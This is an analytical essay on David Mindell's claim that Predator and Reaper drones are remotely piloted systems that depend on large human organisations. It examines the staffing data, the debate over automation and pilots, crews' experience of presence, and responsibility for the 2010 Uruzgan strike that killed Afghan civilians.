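# David Mindell on military drones as remotely human-operated systems

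## Who David Mindell is and what he argues about drones

David Mindell is an engineer and historian of technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies how people and machines share control. He argues that the Predator and the Reaper, two armed drones of the US Air Force, are not autonomous machines. Crews fly them from the ground, and the flights depend on large, organised groups of people. In *Our Robots, Ourselves*, Mindell (2015) uses drones, undersea robots, airliners and Mars rovers to argue more broadly that automation moves human work and responsibility to other places and other people rather than removing them (the relocation claim).

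Mindell came to the subject through deep-sea robotics. He joined the Deep Submergence Laboratory at Woods Hole straight out of college in 1988, he recalled in an October 2015 talk at Google, which VoiceTube reposted with a transcript. There he worked with Jason, a robot on the ocean floor that pilots aboard a ship steered through an optical cable. His MIT faculty page, *David A. Mindell*, lists more than 25 oceanographic expeditions, 34 patents and two professorships, one in the history of engineering and manufacturing and one in aeronautics and astronautics. He is also a civil pilot with more than 1,000 hours in the air, according to MIT News' 2015 article *Robots and us*. An earlier book, *Digital Apollo*, is a history of the computers that helped astronauts land on the Moon. He also has a commercial stake in his outlook, having co-founded Humatics, which develops technology for robots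 working around people.

### The Predator and the Reaper

The Predator, or MQ-1, is a slow propeller aircraft with long, thin wings and a bulge at the nose where a cockpit would normally be. The Air Force adopted it in 1996 to watch the ground and send back live video. In 2002, after the aircraft gained Hellfire missiles, the Air Force changed its designation from RQ-1 (R for reconnaissance) to MQ-1 (M for multi-role). The Reaper, or MQ-9, entered service in 2007 as a larger and more heavily armed successor. According to the U.S. Air Force fact sheets *MQ-1B Predator* and *MQ-9 Reaper*, the Predator has 115 horsepower and carries 450 pounds of payload and two Hellfires, while the Reaper has 900 horsepower and carries 3,750 pounds of payload and up to eight Hellfires.

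Crews use these aircraft mostly for surveillance. The Air Force describes the Reaper's main job as collecting intelligence and its secondary job as striking targets that turn up during a flight. Crews also guard convoys and raids from above, or hold a laser on a target so that another aircraft can hit it. David Deptula, a retired general who was the Air Force's first deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, explains in *Consolidating the Revolution* (2017) how putting cameras and missiles on one aircraft made strikes faster. In the Second World War, he writes, one aircraft photographed the ground, specialists developed and studied the film, planners drew up a mission and other aircraft flew it, which could take many weeks. A Predator crew could find a target, fix its position and fire on it in minutes.

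It takes two crews to fly a mission. One sits at an airfield near the war zone and handles takeoff and landing over a direct radio link, which works only while the antenna has a clear line of sight to the aircraft. In between, a crew in the United States flies the aircraft by satellite. The Air Force calls this remote-split operations. The basic crew, working in a ground control station, is a pilot, who controls the aircraft and commands the mission, and a sensor operator, who controls the cameras and guides the missiles. The pilot generally steers by a colour camera in the nose, according to the U.S. Air Force's *RQ-1/MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (Retired)*, while the sensor operator has separate daylight and infrared cameras. To guide a missile, the sensor operator keeps a laser on the target and the missile homes in on the reflected light.

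The Air Force had retired the Predator by 2019. In October 2015, Mindell's *War Robots Don't Have Minds of Their Own*, an excerpt from the book's chapter on war, described Reapers as rolling off the production line. That line has since closed, and *Heavy losses of MQ-9 Reaper to factor in future plans to divest* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the manufacturer would need two to three years to restart it. The Air Force had about 165 Reapers before the 2026 war with Iran, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and about 135 by mid-May. The Reaper "was built for the uncontested skies" of the counterterrorism years, according to Air Force Times (2026), and the Air Force is looking for a successor. Mindell's evidence therefore comes from aircraft that the Air Force has retired or is looking to replace, which matters for any forecast he draws from it.

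### Remote control, automation and autonomy

In everyday speech, "drone" means any aircraft without a pilot aboard. This usage conflates three things that Mindell's argument depends on distinguishing.

In remote control, a person makes a decision and a machine somewhere else carries it out. When a pilot in Nevada turns a Reaper drone over Afghanistan, the turn is as much the pilot's decision as it would be in a cockpit.

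Automation hands a particular task to the machine. Bentley (2022), in *361st Expeditionary Attack Squadron MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet*, explains that if a Reaper loses its communications link, it can fly by itself to a preprogrammed area until the crew regains control. Bentley describes this as flying "autonomously", which shows how easily automation and autonomy are confused, since the aircraft flies the route unaided but somebody chose the destination beforehand. People still did much of the other work on these aircraft in 2017, when Deptula urged the Pentagon to automate landing, the control of several aircraft at once and the analysis of video.

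Autonomy is a machine's capacity to choose and carry out actions without a person directing each one. It comes in degrees, and a machine can have a lot of it for one task and none for another. Mindell borrows a scale from the MIT engineer Tom Sheridan, on which 1 is fully manual and 10 is fully automatic. He thinks the hardest and most rewarding engineering lies in the middle, at what he calls the "perfect five", where a person can turn automatic functions up or down to suit the situation. He uses the Apollo 11 landing as an example. Mindell found that Neil Armstrong moved from a highly automatic targeting mode to a less automatic one, in which the computer still turned his hand movements into control of the spacecraft, rather than switching off the computer and landing by hand, as the popular story has it.

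How automated a vehicle is doesn't depend on whether anyone is aboard. Some airliners can land without the pilot touching the controls, so a plane full of people may be more automated than a robot that a crew steers from far away. The underwater robot Jason had very little autonomy. Even when it held a constant depth "by itself", the computer controlling its depth was usually on the ship.

The Air Force prefers "remotely piloted aircraft" (RPA) because of this confusion. Deptula writes that it had earlier used "unmanned aerial systems", with "systems" meaning the whole enterprise around the aircraft, and people concluded that the machines ran themselves. He dislikes "drone" even more, because to the military a drone is a flying target, and to everyone else the word suggests a degree of autonomy that these aircraft lack. In an interview, History News Network's *What You Don’t Hear in the Media*,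 he said that there is a pilot, who is simply remote from the aircraft. Deptula was defending the drone programme against its critics, and a name with "piloted" in it helps that defence, but the name is also accurate. The Air Force has not used it consistently. It explains the Q in MQ-1 as "unmanned aircraft system" on its page on the retired Predator, but explains the same letter as "remotely piloted aircraft system" in the Reaper fact sheet.

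### Three myths and four questions

In *Our Robots, Ourselves*, Mindell argues against three beliefs about robots that he calls myths. Hathaway quotes them in a 2016 review of the same title.

The myth of linear progress is the idea that technology moves from direct human involvement to remote presence and then to full autonomy. Remote presence is an operator's sense of being at a distant scene that he or she sees and acts on through a machine. By Mindell's account, the Predator went the other way, losing autonomy between its planning and its use in war. He said in a 2017 *Q&A* with MIT News that its planners first envisioned an aircraft that could fly without any human assistance, but that it ended up needing hundreds of people. Mindell disagrees by name with Peter Singer, the political scientist who wrote *Wired for War*. Singer had argued that policymakers and technology were pushing humans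 "out of the loop", meaning out of the chain of decisions. Mindell answers that there is no evidence that technology does this on its own.

Drones have no pilot on board, but they do not fit the myth of replacement, according to which each new machine simply does the job of a person it displaces. The Air Force counts its drone operations in combat air patrols (CAPs), each of which uses four aircraft to keep a continuous 24-hour presence over a target. Mindell says a single CAP takes more than 150 people to staff. The job also changed, since Predator crews may keep a camera on one farmhouse for hours, which pilots flying over a battlefield do not do. Mindell describes the result as a new kind of aircraft with a new task and new kinds of specialists, and he credits much of that change to the people who used it: the operators, the troops they supported and the commanders who sent them.

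The myth of full autonomy is the idea that robots can operate entirely on their own. In the talk on VoiceTube, Mindell said that engineers had solved unmanned takeoff, flight and landing 20 years earlier, at least where nobody else was using the airport or the airspace. But he argues that a machine free of all human direction would be useless. He expects to find a "wrapper of human control" around anything that looks autonomous, meaning the people who give the machine its purpose and use what it brings back.

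A drone that Mindell helped build illustrates this point better than the Predator does, because it did make some choices itself. He worked with the company Aurora Flight Sciences on a full-size cargo helicopter for the US Navy's research office. The helicopter scanned the terrain with a laser sensor and picked its own landing zone. Marines who had served in Iraq and Afghanistan told the team they were terrified by the prospect of ten tons of helicopter coming at them at 100 knots with no way to know what it would do. So the engineers gave the marine on the ground a few simple commands for sending the helicopter away, making it circle, aborting the landing or having it choose another spot. The commands took 15 minutes to learn. After the trials in 2014, the *Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "Navy Drones With a Mind of Their Own".

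Mindell would ask where a system's people are, who they are, what they are doing and when they are doing it, rather than whether the system is manned or unmanned. For a Reaper, they are at an airfield near the war, in a control station in the United States and in the offices of everyone else who uses the video. Pilots steer, sensor operators aim cameras, and analysts and commanders decide what the pictures mean. Some of the human work takes place during the flight, and some takes place long before it, such as deciding where the aircraft should go if its link fails.

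### The argument as five premises

Mindell makes his case through histories and examples. The numbered version below is a reconstruction from the excerpt, the Google talk and the 2017 interview, and the division into steps is not his.

1. Predators and Reapers do not make decisions on their own. Mindell closes the excerpt on this point: whatever else people think of the Predator, it is not a machine "operating free of human control".

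2. Operating them takes a large, organised group of people. Mindell describes the Predator as part of "a global system", with linked users in widely separated places.

3. Where engineers automated a task, human work moved elsewhere. Mindell asserts this of automation in general. It rarely just mechanises a task, he says, and tends to make the task more complex, add to the workload or shift it around.

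4. Responsibility stays with the people whose judgement shapes the outcome, including people who are nowhere near. Mindell's clearest remark on this concerned computers that overrule a driver or a pilot. Such a design, he said, shifts judgement from the person on the spot to "a group of people sitting around the table six months before". He was not talking about drones, and he spoke of judgement where the premise speaks of responsibility; both extensions belong to the reconstruction.

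5. Later military robots will follow the same pattern. In the interview with MIT News Mindell said that they would "likely" keep some link to human commanders and analysts.

The relocation claim is the conclusion, and its premises need different kinds of support. Premises 1 and 2 describe two aircraft, and crew lists and operating procedures can settle them. A large crew isn't enough to establish premise 3, because an aircraft might need many people only because their tasks haven't been automated, and the tasks on Deptula's list had still not been automated in 2017. Premise 4 adds a moral claim, which needs a further argument showing that responsibility moved with the work, even if the work has moved. Premise 5 generalizes from past cases, and Mindell presents it that way. When asked at Google whether his view would hold in 20 years, he called it an empirical argument and said that he could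 be wrong.

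## How many people a Predator or Reaper needs, and what they do

Mindell begins his case that drones depend on large groups of people with staffing figures. He puts the number at more than 150 people per combat air patrol, and reports in the 2015 excerpt that the Air Force bought enough Predators to fly more than sixty patrols. In 2009 Predator operations used nearly 4 per cent of all Air Force personnel and more than 9 per cent of its pilots. In 2012 the service put more drone operators through initial training than fighter and bomber pilots combined.

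Other counts run from about 100 people per patrol to more than 200, depending on whom they include. Todd Harrison, a defence budget analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, counts 108 in the center's *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force* (2021), which General Atomics, the maker of both aircraft, helped to fund. He puts 49 people at mission control in the United States and 59 at the airfield near the war, and leaves out the analysts who study the video. General Philip Breedlove, who ran the Air Force's operations and plans staff in 2010, included the analysts and got 180 to 200. He called staffing these aircraft the service's "No. 1 manning problem", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Reaper Harvest* (2011). Creech Air Force Base's *Top 10 RPA myths busted* gives the Air Force's own figure of nearly 200.

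*The U.S. Military's Force Structure* (Congressional Budget Office, 2021) gives the newest official staffing figures for the Reaper. A squadron of 12 Reapers has 380 military personnel of its own, or 1,020 including supporting units and a share of administration. One patrol uses four aircraft, so it accounts for about 127 people by the first count and 340 by the second. Neither count includes video analysts, civilians or contractors. The second count probably explains Mindell's figure of 4 per cent. Forty patrols at 150 people each would require 6,000 people, less than 2 per cent of the roughly 330,000 on active duty in 2009. At 340 people each, they would require 13,600, or about 4 per cent.

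The Air Force has struggled to fill crew positions. In September 2019 it had 1,320 pilots for 1,652 funded positions and 919 sensor operators for 1,277, according to *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office.

### Who the people are

The control station has three seats, for the pilot, the sensor operator and the mission intelligence coordinator, who links the other two to analysts, commanders and ground troops. If each person works 40 hours a week, filling one seat for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people, so filling three takes 12.6, or about 13.

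Real crews are much bigger than this minimum, partly because of limits on flying time and rules on rest. Harrison gives ten pilots and ten sensor operators at mission control, plus three of each at the airfield. Ten coordinators bring the total to 36, so about three-quarters of Mindell's 150 people are outside the crew.

The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) has a breakdown by role, which adds up to 212 people:

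| Role | People per patrol |
|---|---|
| Maintenance | 77 |
| Leadership | 39 |
| Video analysis crew | 30 |
| Weapons and tactics | 16 |
| Pilots | 14 |
| Sensor operators | 14 |
| Signals intelligence | 12 |
| Mission coordinators | 10 |

Maintainers are the largest group. A pilot can work remotely from Nevada, but most maintainers have to be with the aircraft to do jobs such as changing the engine oil. A smaller number work at mission control and the intelligence sites, where there are no aircraft and they presumably keep the computers and communications running. The analysts, some of them contractors, watch the video at several intelligence hubs and pass on whatever seems worth knowing.

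Other people work on a patrol before takeoff. Air Force Reserve Command describes a briefing in which the crew reviews an analyst's information, after which weather staff decide whether it is safe to fly. Bad weather can affect a drone more than a fighter, a bomber or an airliner. By the end of planning, people from five career fields have worked on the patrol. During the flight, crews also talk to military lawyers, whom The Guardian mentions but doesn't include in its count.

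### From a tent in Hungary to a control station in Nevada

Some of these jobs did not exist when the Predator first flew in a war. Their history is a main subject of *The MQ-9 Reaper remotely piloted aircraft*, Timothy Cullen's 2011 doctoral thesis at MIT. Cullen was an Air Force fighter pilot and Mindell was his adviser, so the thesis is good evidence about drone crews but not independent confirmation of Mindell's views.

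Cullen interviewed 50 pilots, 26 sensor operators, 13 mission intelligence coordinators and 8 imagery analysts in 2009 and 2010, and watched training missions at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico. Geographical Imaginations' *Predatory networks*, a long blog summary of the thesis, gives these numbers and complains about the heavy redactions in the published text. Pilots and sensor operators are overrepresented in the sample, making up 76 of the 97 interviewees but only a small minority of the people on a patrol. The sample includes no maintainers.

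Over the Balkans in the 1990s, the crew had little to do with the wider mission. Cullen calls them "a passive source of data". The pilot programmed the autopilot to fly between targets and monitored the route, while two sensor operators found the targets and captured the images. The control station was not allowed to handle classified information. A planning cell worked in a tent outside, and the two groups spoke by telephone or through the tent flaps. The cell received a list of 50 to 300 targets from an operations centre in Vicenza, Italy. It sent the video to commanders and to 10 or 12 analysts in the United States, who posted clips and annotated stills on a classified web page. At first, 72 hours could pass between a request and an image.

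At that time the crews worked from the region, first in Albania and then in Hungary, and later in Kuwait and Pakistan. In 2002 and 2003 some Air Force crews returned from secondment to the CIA and argued for flying the missions from Nevada, where they would have better access to secure networks and intelligence. Remote-split operations began in 2003, and a single mission intelligence coordinator inside the control station replaced the planning cell. Crews could now talk directly, by voice or in secure chat rooms, to commanders, lawyers, analysts and troops on the ground. Air Force commanders also visited Iraq and Afghanistan to get to know the units they were supporting.

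This history supports only half of premise 3, which holds that human work moved elsewhere when engineers automated a task. The work did move, but automation did not cause this, since the aircraft had an autopilot from the start, when crews had the least say in the mission. The satellite link made the move possible, and the crews pushed for it because they wanted a larger part in the war. Cullen found that they reorganised the control station and their own tasks, and went from gathering data, which had low status, to assessing threats and contributing to commanders' decisions. Arming the aircraft sped up this change.

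The same history casts doubt on Mindell's remark to MIT News that the Predator was "originally envisioned as fully autonomous". The GNAT-750, the prototype that flew over Bosnia, could go no more than 150 miles from its ground control station because it depended on a direct radio link. The early Predators had a crew of three on the ground. Someone may have hoped for full autonomy earlier, but Mindell named no planner or document in the interview. Cullen's account supports a weaker version, in which the pilot began by supervising an autopilot and the crew became more involved as the system matured. This still counts against the view that technology always moves towards autonomy, but it is a smaller reversal than the one Mindell described.

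### People per hour in the air

A patrol needs a lot of people partly because it runs day and night, and any machine that has to watch one place continuously will need several shifts of people, however capable it is. Demand also grew much faster than the Air Force had expected. In 2003 its planners were working out how to reach 24 patrols by 2010, and by January 2011 it was flying 50. An earlier GAO report found that the number of drone pilots the Air Force required had risen by 76 per cent since fiscal year 2013, while the number of fighter pilots it required had stayed about the same.

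The headcount means little without a comparison. The Congressional Budget Office gives 560 direct personnel and 1,920 in total for 12 KC-135 tankers, compared with 380 and 1,020 for 12 Reapers. Tankers do a different job, but Harrison compared drones with crewed surveillance aircraft and found that the drones had lower personnel costs, especially per flight hour, because they spend so much more time in the air. A Reaper flew almost 1,500 hours a year at its peak, while crewed surveillance aircraft typically fly 400 to 800. If both had the same number of staff, the crewed aircraft would need roughly two to four times as many people per flight hour.

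This comparison slightly favours the drones, because the crewed aircraft with the highest personnel costs include the E-3 and the RC-135, large jets that carry many specialists. The RC-26, a small crewed turboprop, is a fairer match. It costs about the same to run as the Predator and the Reaper, roughly $5,000 an hour or less, according to Acquisition Talk's *CBO compares cost of UAS and manned ISR aircraft* (2021). That figure measures cost rather than staffing, but it gives no sign that taking the pilot out of the aircraft greatly reduced or increased the labour needed.

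Harrison also has a good argument for leaving out the analysts. The number of analysts depends on how much video comes in, and the same cameras flying the same hours on a crewed aircraft would produce the same video. If he is right, a large part of Mindell's 150 says nothing about whether a machine can fly without people. Premise 2 survives, since it holds only that the operation takes a large, organised group. But Mindell uses the number to rebut the word "unmanned", and for that purpose the maintainers and analysts prove too much: by the same reasoning, a fighter with one seat is a machine with a crew of dozens. (Mindell might well accept that.)

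The analysts are better evidence that new machines create new work. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Balancing Act* reported that the Air Force capped its fleet at 65 patrols partly because the sensors were collecting data at rates that "vastly exceed what our analysts can fully exploit", in the words of Air Force secretary Michael Donley. A sensor pod called Gorgon Stare was meant to raise the output of one Reaper from a single video stream to ten, and later to 65. On a patrol of the Global Hawk, a larger, high-altitude drone, about 160 of the 260 people were imagery analysts, according to the same magazine's *Apples and Oranges*.

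The drones also did not replace crewed surveillance aircraft. Commanders used both the Global Hawk and the U-2, a crewed spy plane with an overlapping role. By 2015 the Global Hawk fleet was flying more than 32,000 hours a year, while the U-2 fleet still flew its usual 16,000 to 17,000.

### Whether the seat needs a pilot

Mary "Missy" Cummings, who directed MIT's Humans and Automation Laboratory and had flown F/A-18 fighters for the Navy, criticized the staffing on different grounds. She argued in the *Harvard National Security Journal* in 2010 that automation had made traditional piloting skill unnecessary and that the Air Force kept using pilots because of its culture. She distinguished manual control, in which a person flies with stick and rudder, from supervisory control, in which a person occasionally directs a machine that handles the flying. She said drones used supervisory control,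 and anyone who could use a home computer could learn to operate one. In her laboratory, people who had never flown a drone steered one with an iPhone after three minutes of training, and many could read the 20/30 line of an eye chart through the drone's webcam.

Her best evidence came from the Army, which trained drone operators in about ten weeks and had them point and click. The Air Force required two years of pilot training for what she called the same vehicles and let its pilots use a joystick, "in a clear attempt to uphold a pilot-centric culture". This approach took longer and also led to lost aircraft, because satellite delay makes manual flying risky. She wrote that roughly half of all Predator accidents were due to pilot error.

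A test with a webcam and an eye chart is very different from flying a Reaper over Afghanistan. The comparison with the Army isn't quite even either, since Army crews tended to fly local missions in one region, while Air Force crews covered wider areas that could include uncontrolled airspace. But the Air Force has since conceded part of her point. In 2010 it created a separate career for drone pilots, with its own training, which by some estimates costs 95 per cent less per pilot than traditional training. These specialists made up 18 per cent of its drone pilots in December 2013 and 64 per cent six years later. But in 2021 the Air Force still let only officers fly the Reaper, and a fifth of its drone-pilot posts were empty at the last count. The Institute for Defense Analyses had suggested in 2016 that civilian employees could do some of the work if the Air Force split missions into parts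 such as transit and surveillance.

Even if Cummings is right, a drone still needs an operator. Her argument changes who that person is and how long the training takes, but not the need for maintainers and analysts. It doesn't refute premise 1 either, because a machine that flies where an operator clicks isn't deciding for itself where to go. She also said that drone operations as a whole were "by no means easy", since they required more coordination between agencies and produced more video than decision-makers could absorb. She and Mindell largely agreed on where the human work had gone.

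In 2014, David Blair and Nick Helms, who had flown both crewed aircraft and drones, complained that drone crews were still struggling for acceptance inside their own service. Their article *The Swarm, the Cloud, and the Importance of Getting There First*, which thanks Mindell for his advice, describes skills that changed without disappearing. During their first year on the Predator, they found it harder to learn to work through satellites and computer networks than to learn the aircraft. They lost some of their feel for engine sounds and vibrations and had to start worrying about the area a satellite covers, because flying out of it could cut their control link.

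The argument over whether drone crews were "real" pilots affected the terms they used and how their flight time was recorded. Cullen found that one Reaper squadron renamed its sensor ball a "targeting pod" and its mission intelligence coordinator an "intelligence crewmember" to sound more like a fighter unit. Air Force Magazine (2016) reported that in April 2016 the Air Force announced that crews could log combat time when their aircraft flew in hostile airspace, wherever the crews themselves were, and that Predator units would become attack squadrons. Mindell writes that the identities of the aircraft and the pilots evolved together, "each struggling for stability and recognition". This lends Cummings some support, because if crews shaped their jobs partly to gain standing, the staffing of a drone reflects what its crews wanted as well as what the aircraft required.

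### Automatic landing and several aircraft per crew

Landing is the clearest test of premise 3, because automation took over a job that particular people had been doing. A signal takes a little over half a second to travel from a ground station to the aircraft by satellite and back. That delay is too long for landing by hand, so each patrol had its own pilots and sensor operators at the airfield.

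Cummings wrote in 2010 that the Air Force had recently ordered the automation of all takeoffs and landings, but this took more than a decade. In July 2021, a test squadron at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada used an automatic system and the satellite link to taxi a Reaper and take off from Creech, 55.6 miles away. Air Combat Command then declared the system ready. The Air Force has since begun teaching the method to new Reaper crews, which greatly reduces the people and equipment needed at the airfield, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*. A human crew still oversees each takeoff and landing for safety.

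Part of the work has therefore moved from the airfield to the crew at the other end of the satellite link, as Mindell would predict, but part of it has disappeared. Under the old system, a pilot and a sensor operator had to stand by at the airfield throughout a flight of 16 hours or more in case the aircraft came back early, which nobody has to do now. On Harrison's figures, full automation could remove six of the 59 people at the airfield. The reduction is small because nearly all the others maintain the aircraft, but it is evidence against the strict claim that automation only relocates work.

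Having one crew fly several aircraft would, in theory, free more people. In 2011 Colonel James Gear, who led the Air Force's task force on these aircraft, said that the Predator and the Reaper would both be capable of it in the near term. Ten years later Harrison found that the Air Force still required a pilot and a sensor operator for every aircraft in flight. If each crew at mission control flew two aircraft, for example, a patrol would need about ten pilots and sensor operators there instead of twenty, a cut of ten people from a total of 150 or more. Blair and Helms wanted crews to direct several aircraft at once in order to collect more intelligence, but people would have to analyse that extra intelligence too.

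## Judgement and responsibility when the crew is far away

Under Premise 4, responsibility stays with the people whose judgement shapes the outcome, however far away they are. Many critics of drones worry that distance spoils that judgement. Philip Alston, a United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned of a "PlayStation mentality" in young crews who kill with joysticks. *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Jevglevskaja and Galliott, 2019) compares this image of drone crews with what crews themselves have said and written.

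### Presence, danger and emotion

Remote presence, the sense of being at a distant scene, does not require physical danger. A Predator crew in Nevada can feel present at a strike even though the people in the truck below the aircraft cannot shoot back at them. Remote presence is also different from emotional involvement. A crew member may feel horror at a scene he can do nothing about, or feel fully present at a strike but feel little for the people it kills.

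In the excerpt from his book, Mindell writes that Predator pilots feel "deeply present on the battlefield", though technology mediates the feeling. He quotes an operator who denied having a detached "Nintendo mentality" and said, "I'm taking real lives" and "I have to be really responsible for my actions." Mindell adds that this experience comes as much from relationships with other people as from the equipment.

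Cullen's interviews with Reaper crews support this. Sensor operators described "becoming the camera" and feeling as if they were above the battlefield, according to the summary on Geographical Imaginations, the blog of the geographer Derek Gregory. Cullen also found that arming the Predator turned its pilots into "decision makers", because they could now cause effects on the ground, watch them and adjust. But crews couldn't tell from the camera alone what they were looking at. Even on scripted training missions they kept asking "What is that?" and had to settle the question with commanders and analysts elsewhere. Elish (2018), in *24/7*, a doctoral thesis on the people who run drone operations, notes that regular contact with American troops gave crews much of their sense of being there. That sense of presence is one-sided, because crews talk to the soldiers they protect but never to the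 people they watch.

The largest study of these crews supports Mindell's account of the operator. Joseph Campo, an Air Force officer who had flown both the Predator and the Reaper, interviewed 111 crew members from 13 squadrons, all of whom had killed someone by remote control. None thought the work was like playing a video game. More than 20 per cent reported both positive and negative emotions about the same strike. About 4 per cent (four or five people) had opted out of a strike to avoid killing, and half of those had tried to hide it from their leaders. The refusals were few, but they bear on premise 4 more directly than the emotions do, because a person who can decline to fire is exercising judgement.

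Campo found the strongest reactions after missions that endangered friendly troops or that harmed, or nearly harmed, bystanders. Neither high-definition video nor watching a target for a long time before killing him made a measurable difference. This fits poorly with an idea that David Blair, the drone pilot who wrote with Helms about the skills of the job, developed with House. They hold that what matters is "cognitive" distance, which shrinks as the picture sharpens and the crew watches for longer.

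In *The Distance Paradox*, Lee uses their idea to interpret his study of the Royal Air Force's Reaper crews. He observed two squadrons and conducted 90 interviews between 2016 and 2018. He found that crews were farther from their targets than ever before, yet at full zoom they saw people about as closely as a First World War pilot saw an enemy aircraft 100 yards away. One sensor operator helped on a school trip and, 18 hours after coming home, was at work watching a prisoner being beheaded, unable to stop it. He was in no danger, but the scene plainly affected him.

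The psychological harm extends to people who do not operate the aircraft. Lee cites an American Air Force surgeon's report that nearly one in five imagery analysts had witnessed a rape within the past year. Some researchers call the result "moral injury", a term Lee treats as contested. It means lasting harm from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates a person's deepest moral beliefs.

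These studies share a weakness, which is that crews were asked about a comparison that belittles them, and in Campo's case a fellow officer was asking. There is also little public testimony. Jevglevskaja and Galliott counted only three book-length personal accounts by 2019, and they warn against generalising from so few people. Some of those people partly accept the comparison. One operator said the job was like playing the same level of a video game every day for four years, and an experienced pilot who trained 19-year-old recruits worried that gaming had made them less aware of how serious the work was.

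Most crew members, then, seem to know very well that they are killing people, but that doesn't mean they judge well whom to kill. Gregory, in Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, cites an analysis of military incident data from Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011, in which drones were ten times more likely than conventional strike aircraft to cause civilian casualties. The two may have attacked different kinds of target, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure crews' judgement. But it doesn't support the hope that a close view leads to careful strikes.

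### Mindell's case for blaming people

Mindell makes the moral argument most directly in an essay for Time. He writes that the "'technology' itself does not do anything". A drone's behaviour is human behaviour, and people who dislike it should take it up with the humans concerned. Even a drone that flies a pre-programmed route is carrying out instructions that somebody "up the line" prepared. People also make the policies behind drone warfare, so he argues that the public should debate those policies rather than the technology.

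Mindell doesn't use this argument to excuse the drone programme. He grants that political leaders can use drones for targeted assassinations that are at odds with traditional military morality. He also asks, without answering, whether it is honourable to fight from thousands of miles away, and notes that operators suffer the stresses of combat without physical risk.

Taken literally, the line about technology is wrong. Cullen found that putting missiles on the Predator changed what its crews had to decide. Mindell presumably means only that a machine can't deserve the blame, which is hard to dispute for a Predator. But that isn't enough to keep responsibility with people in any useful sense. Even if people made every choice that led to a strike, it's possible that none of them had both the knowledge and the authority to answer for it.

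### The strike in Uruzgan

In the early hours of 21 February 2010, American Special Forces and about 30 Afghan soldiers and police landed near Khod, a village in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province, to look for a Taliban explosives factory. Intercepted radio calls suggested that fighters were gathering to attack them. The crew of an American gunship noticed vehicles a few miles to the north heading towards the village, and at about five o'clock a Predator crew began watching them too.

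The people in the vehicles were civilians. Most were Hazaras, an ethnic group that the Taliban had persecuted, and they were travelling together for safety. Some were going to look for work in Iran, and others were going to university, to medical appointments or to visit relatives.

Five groups of people had a part in what followed:

| Group | Where | Job that night |
|---|---|---|
| Ground commander and his air controller | Khod | Decide whether to attack and direct the aircraft by radio |
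| Predator crew | Creech, Nevada | Watch the vehicles and report to the controller |
| Screeners | Hurlburt Field, Florida | Study the Predator's video and send the crew typed messages |
| Special operations headquarters | Kandahar, Afghanistan | Supervise the operation |
| Two helicopter crews | Near Tarin Kowt, Afghanistan | Attack if the commander cleared them |

Major General Timothy McHale investigated the strike for the US military. His file is about 2,000 pages long and includes a transcript of the Predator crew's conversation. Holder (2021) describes it in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* as the only public record of a drone crew's activities during a live operation. Gregory uses it to reconstruct the night minute by minute in Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*.

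At 5.34 the pilot and the sensor operator thought they saw a man carrying a rifle, and the screeners reported a "possible weapon". The pilot told the air controller at once. Two minutes later the screeners reported at least one child near a vehicle, and the crew were much harder to convince. The sensor operator swore and demanded a still picture. The pilot complained that the screeners were quick to call children but not a rifle. He passed the report on, but said "two possible children" where the screeners had said "two children".

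At 5.40 the screeners saw a man help a child into a vehicle. At about the same time the crew thought they saw a scuffle in the back of the pickup, and the pilot told the controller, without consulting the screeners, that this was a "potential use of human shields". Later, after more discussion among the crew, the screeners and the controller, the children were described as "adolescents". The distinction made no difference to the controller, who said, "Twelve to thirteen years old with a weapon is just as dangerous." When the travellers stopped for dawn prayers, the crew took it as a sign that they were Taliban.

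Meanwhile the ground commander had asked for more aircraft, using "AirTIC", an informal Special Forces label for a precaution taken before any fighting starts. By the time the request reached the helicopter crews, it had become a "TIC", or "troops in contact", which meant that soldiers were already fighting. The crews scrambled as if to an emergency.

The officer on duty in Kandahar could have slowed things down. He was a captain three weeks into a job that normally went to a major, and the Predator's video was playing on a giant screen in his operations centre. He acknowledged the reports as they came in and did little else. He didn't wake the three officers senior to him who were asleep nearby, or call a military lawyer.

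At 8.46 the two helicopters destroyed all three vehicles. By then, according to Holder, the vehicles were 21 kilometres from Khod and had been driving west, away from it, for almost three hours. The ground commander could not see them and relied on the Predator crew's reports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). The helicopter crews stopped firing when they noticed brightly coloured clothing, which suggested women were below. The first reports of children came in within 25 minutes.

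U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) put the toll at up to 23 killed and 12 injured. Holder writes that the investigators identified only 15 or 16 of the dead, while elders from the victims' villages identified 23. The Army made 23 compensation payments to the families of those killed.

The Predator did not fire. In a statement that June, the US Air Force (2010) conceded that "mistakes were made" but pointed out that its drones had delivered no weapons. This reveals little about the crew's part in the deaths, because drones often observed for other aircraft and a crew could do great harm through what it reported. In 2010 drones released only 278 of the 5,102 bombs and missiles that coalition aircraft used in Afghanistan, about 5 per cent.

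### Who answered for it

McHale blamed the Predator crew and the command posts above the ground commander. He found that the crew had "ignored or downplayed" information suggesting that the vehicles were not an attacking force, and that the command posts had failed to analyse what they were receiving. He also criticised the decision to attack and the vague terms everyone had used. The command posts then took 12 hours to report the likely civilian deaths. The special operations headquarters at first refused to report them, although the Predator's video showed women and children at the scene, according to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*.

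General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the coalition forces, reprimanded four officers, including leaders at battalion and brigade level, and admonished two junior ones. A reprimand of this kind usually ends a career. The Predator crew were not among the six. McHale was running an Army inquiry, so he could fault an Air Force crew but had no power to recommend punishing them, and McChrystal asked the Air Force to look into their conduct. The main screener in Florida was a civilian contractor and therefore beyond military discipline altogether. (Her team had at least reported the children.)

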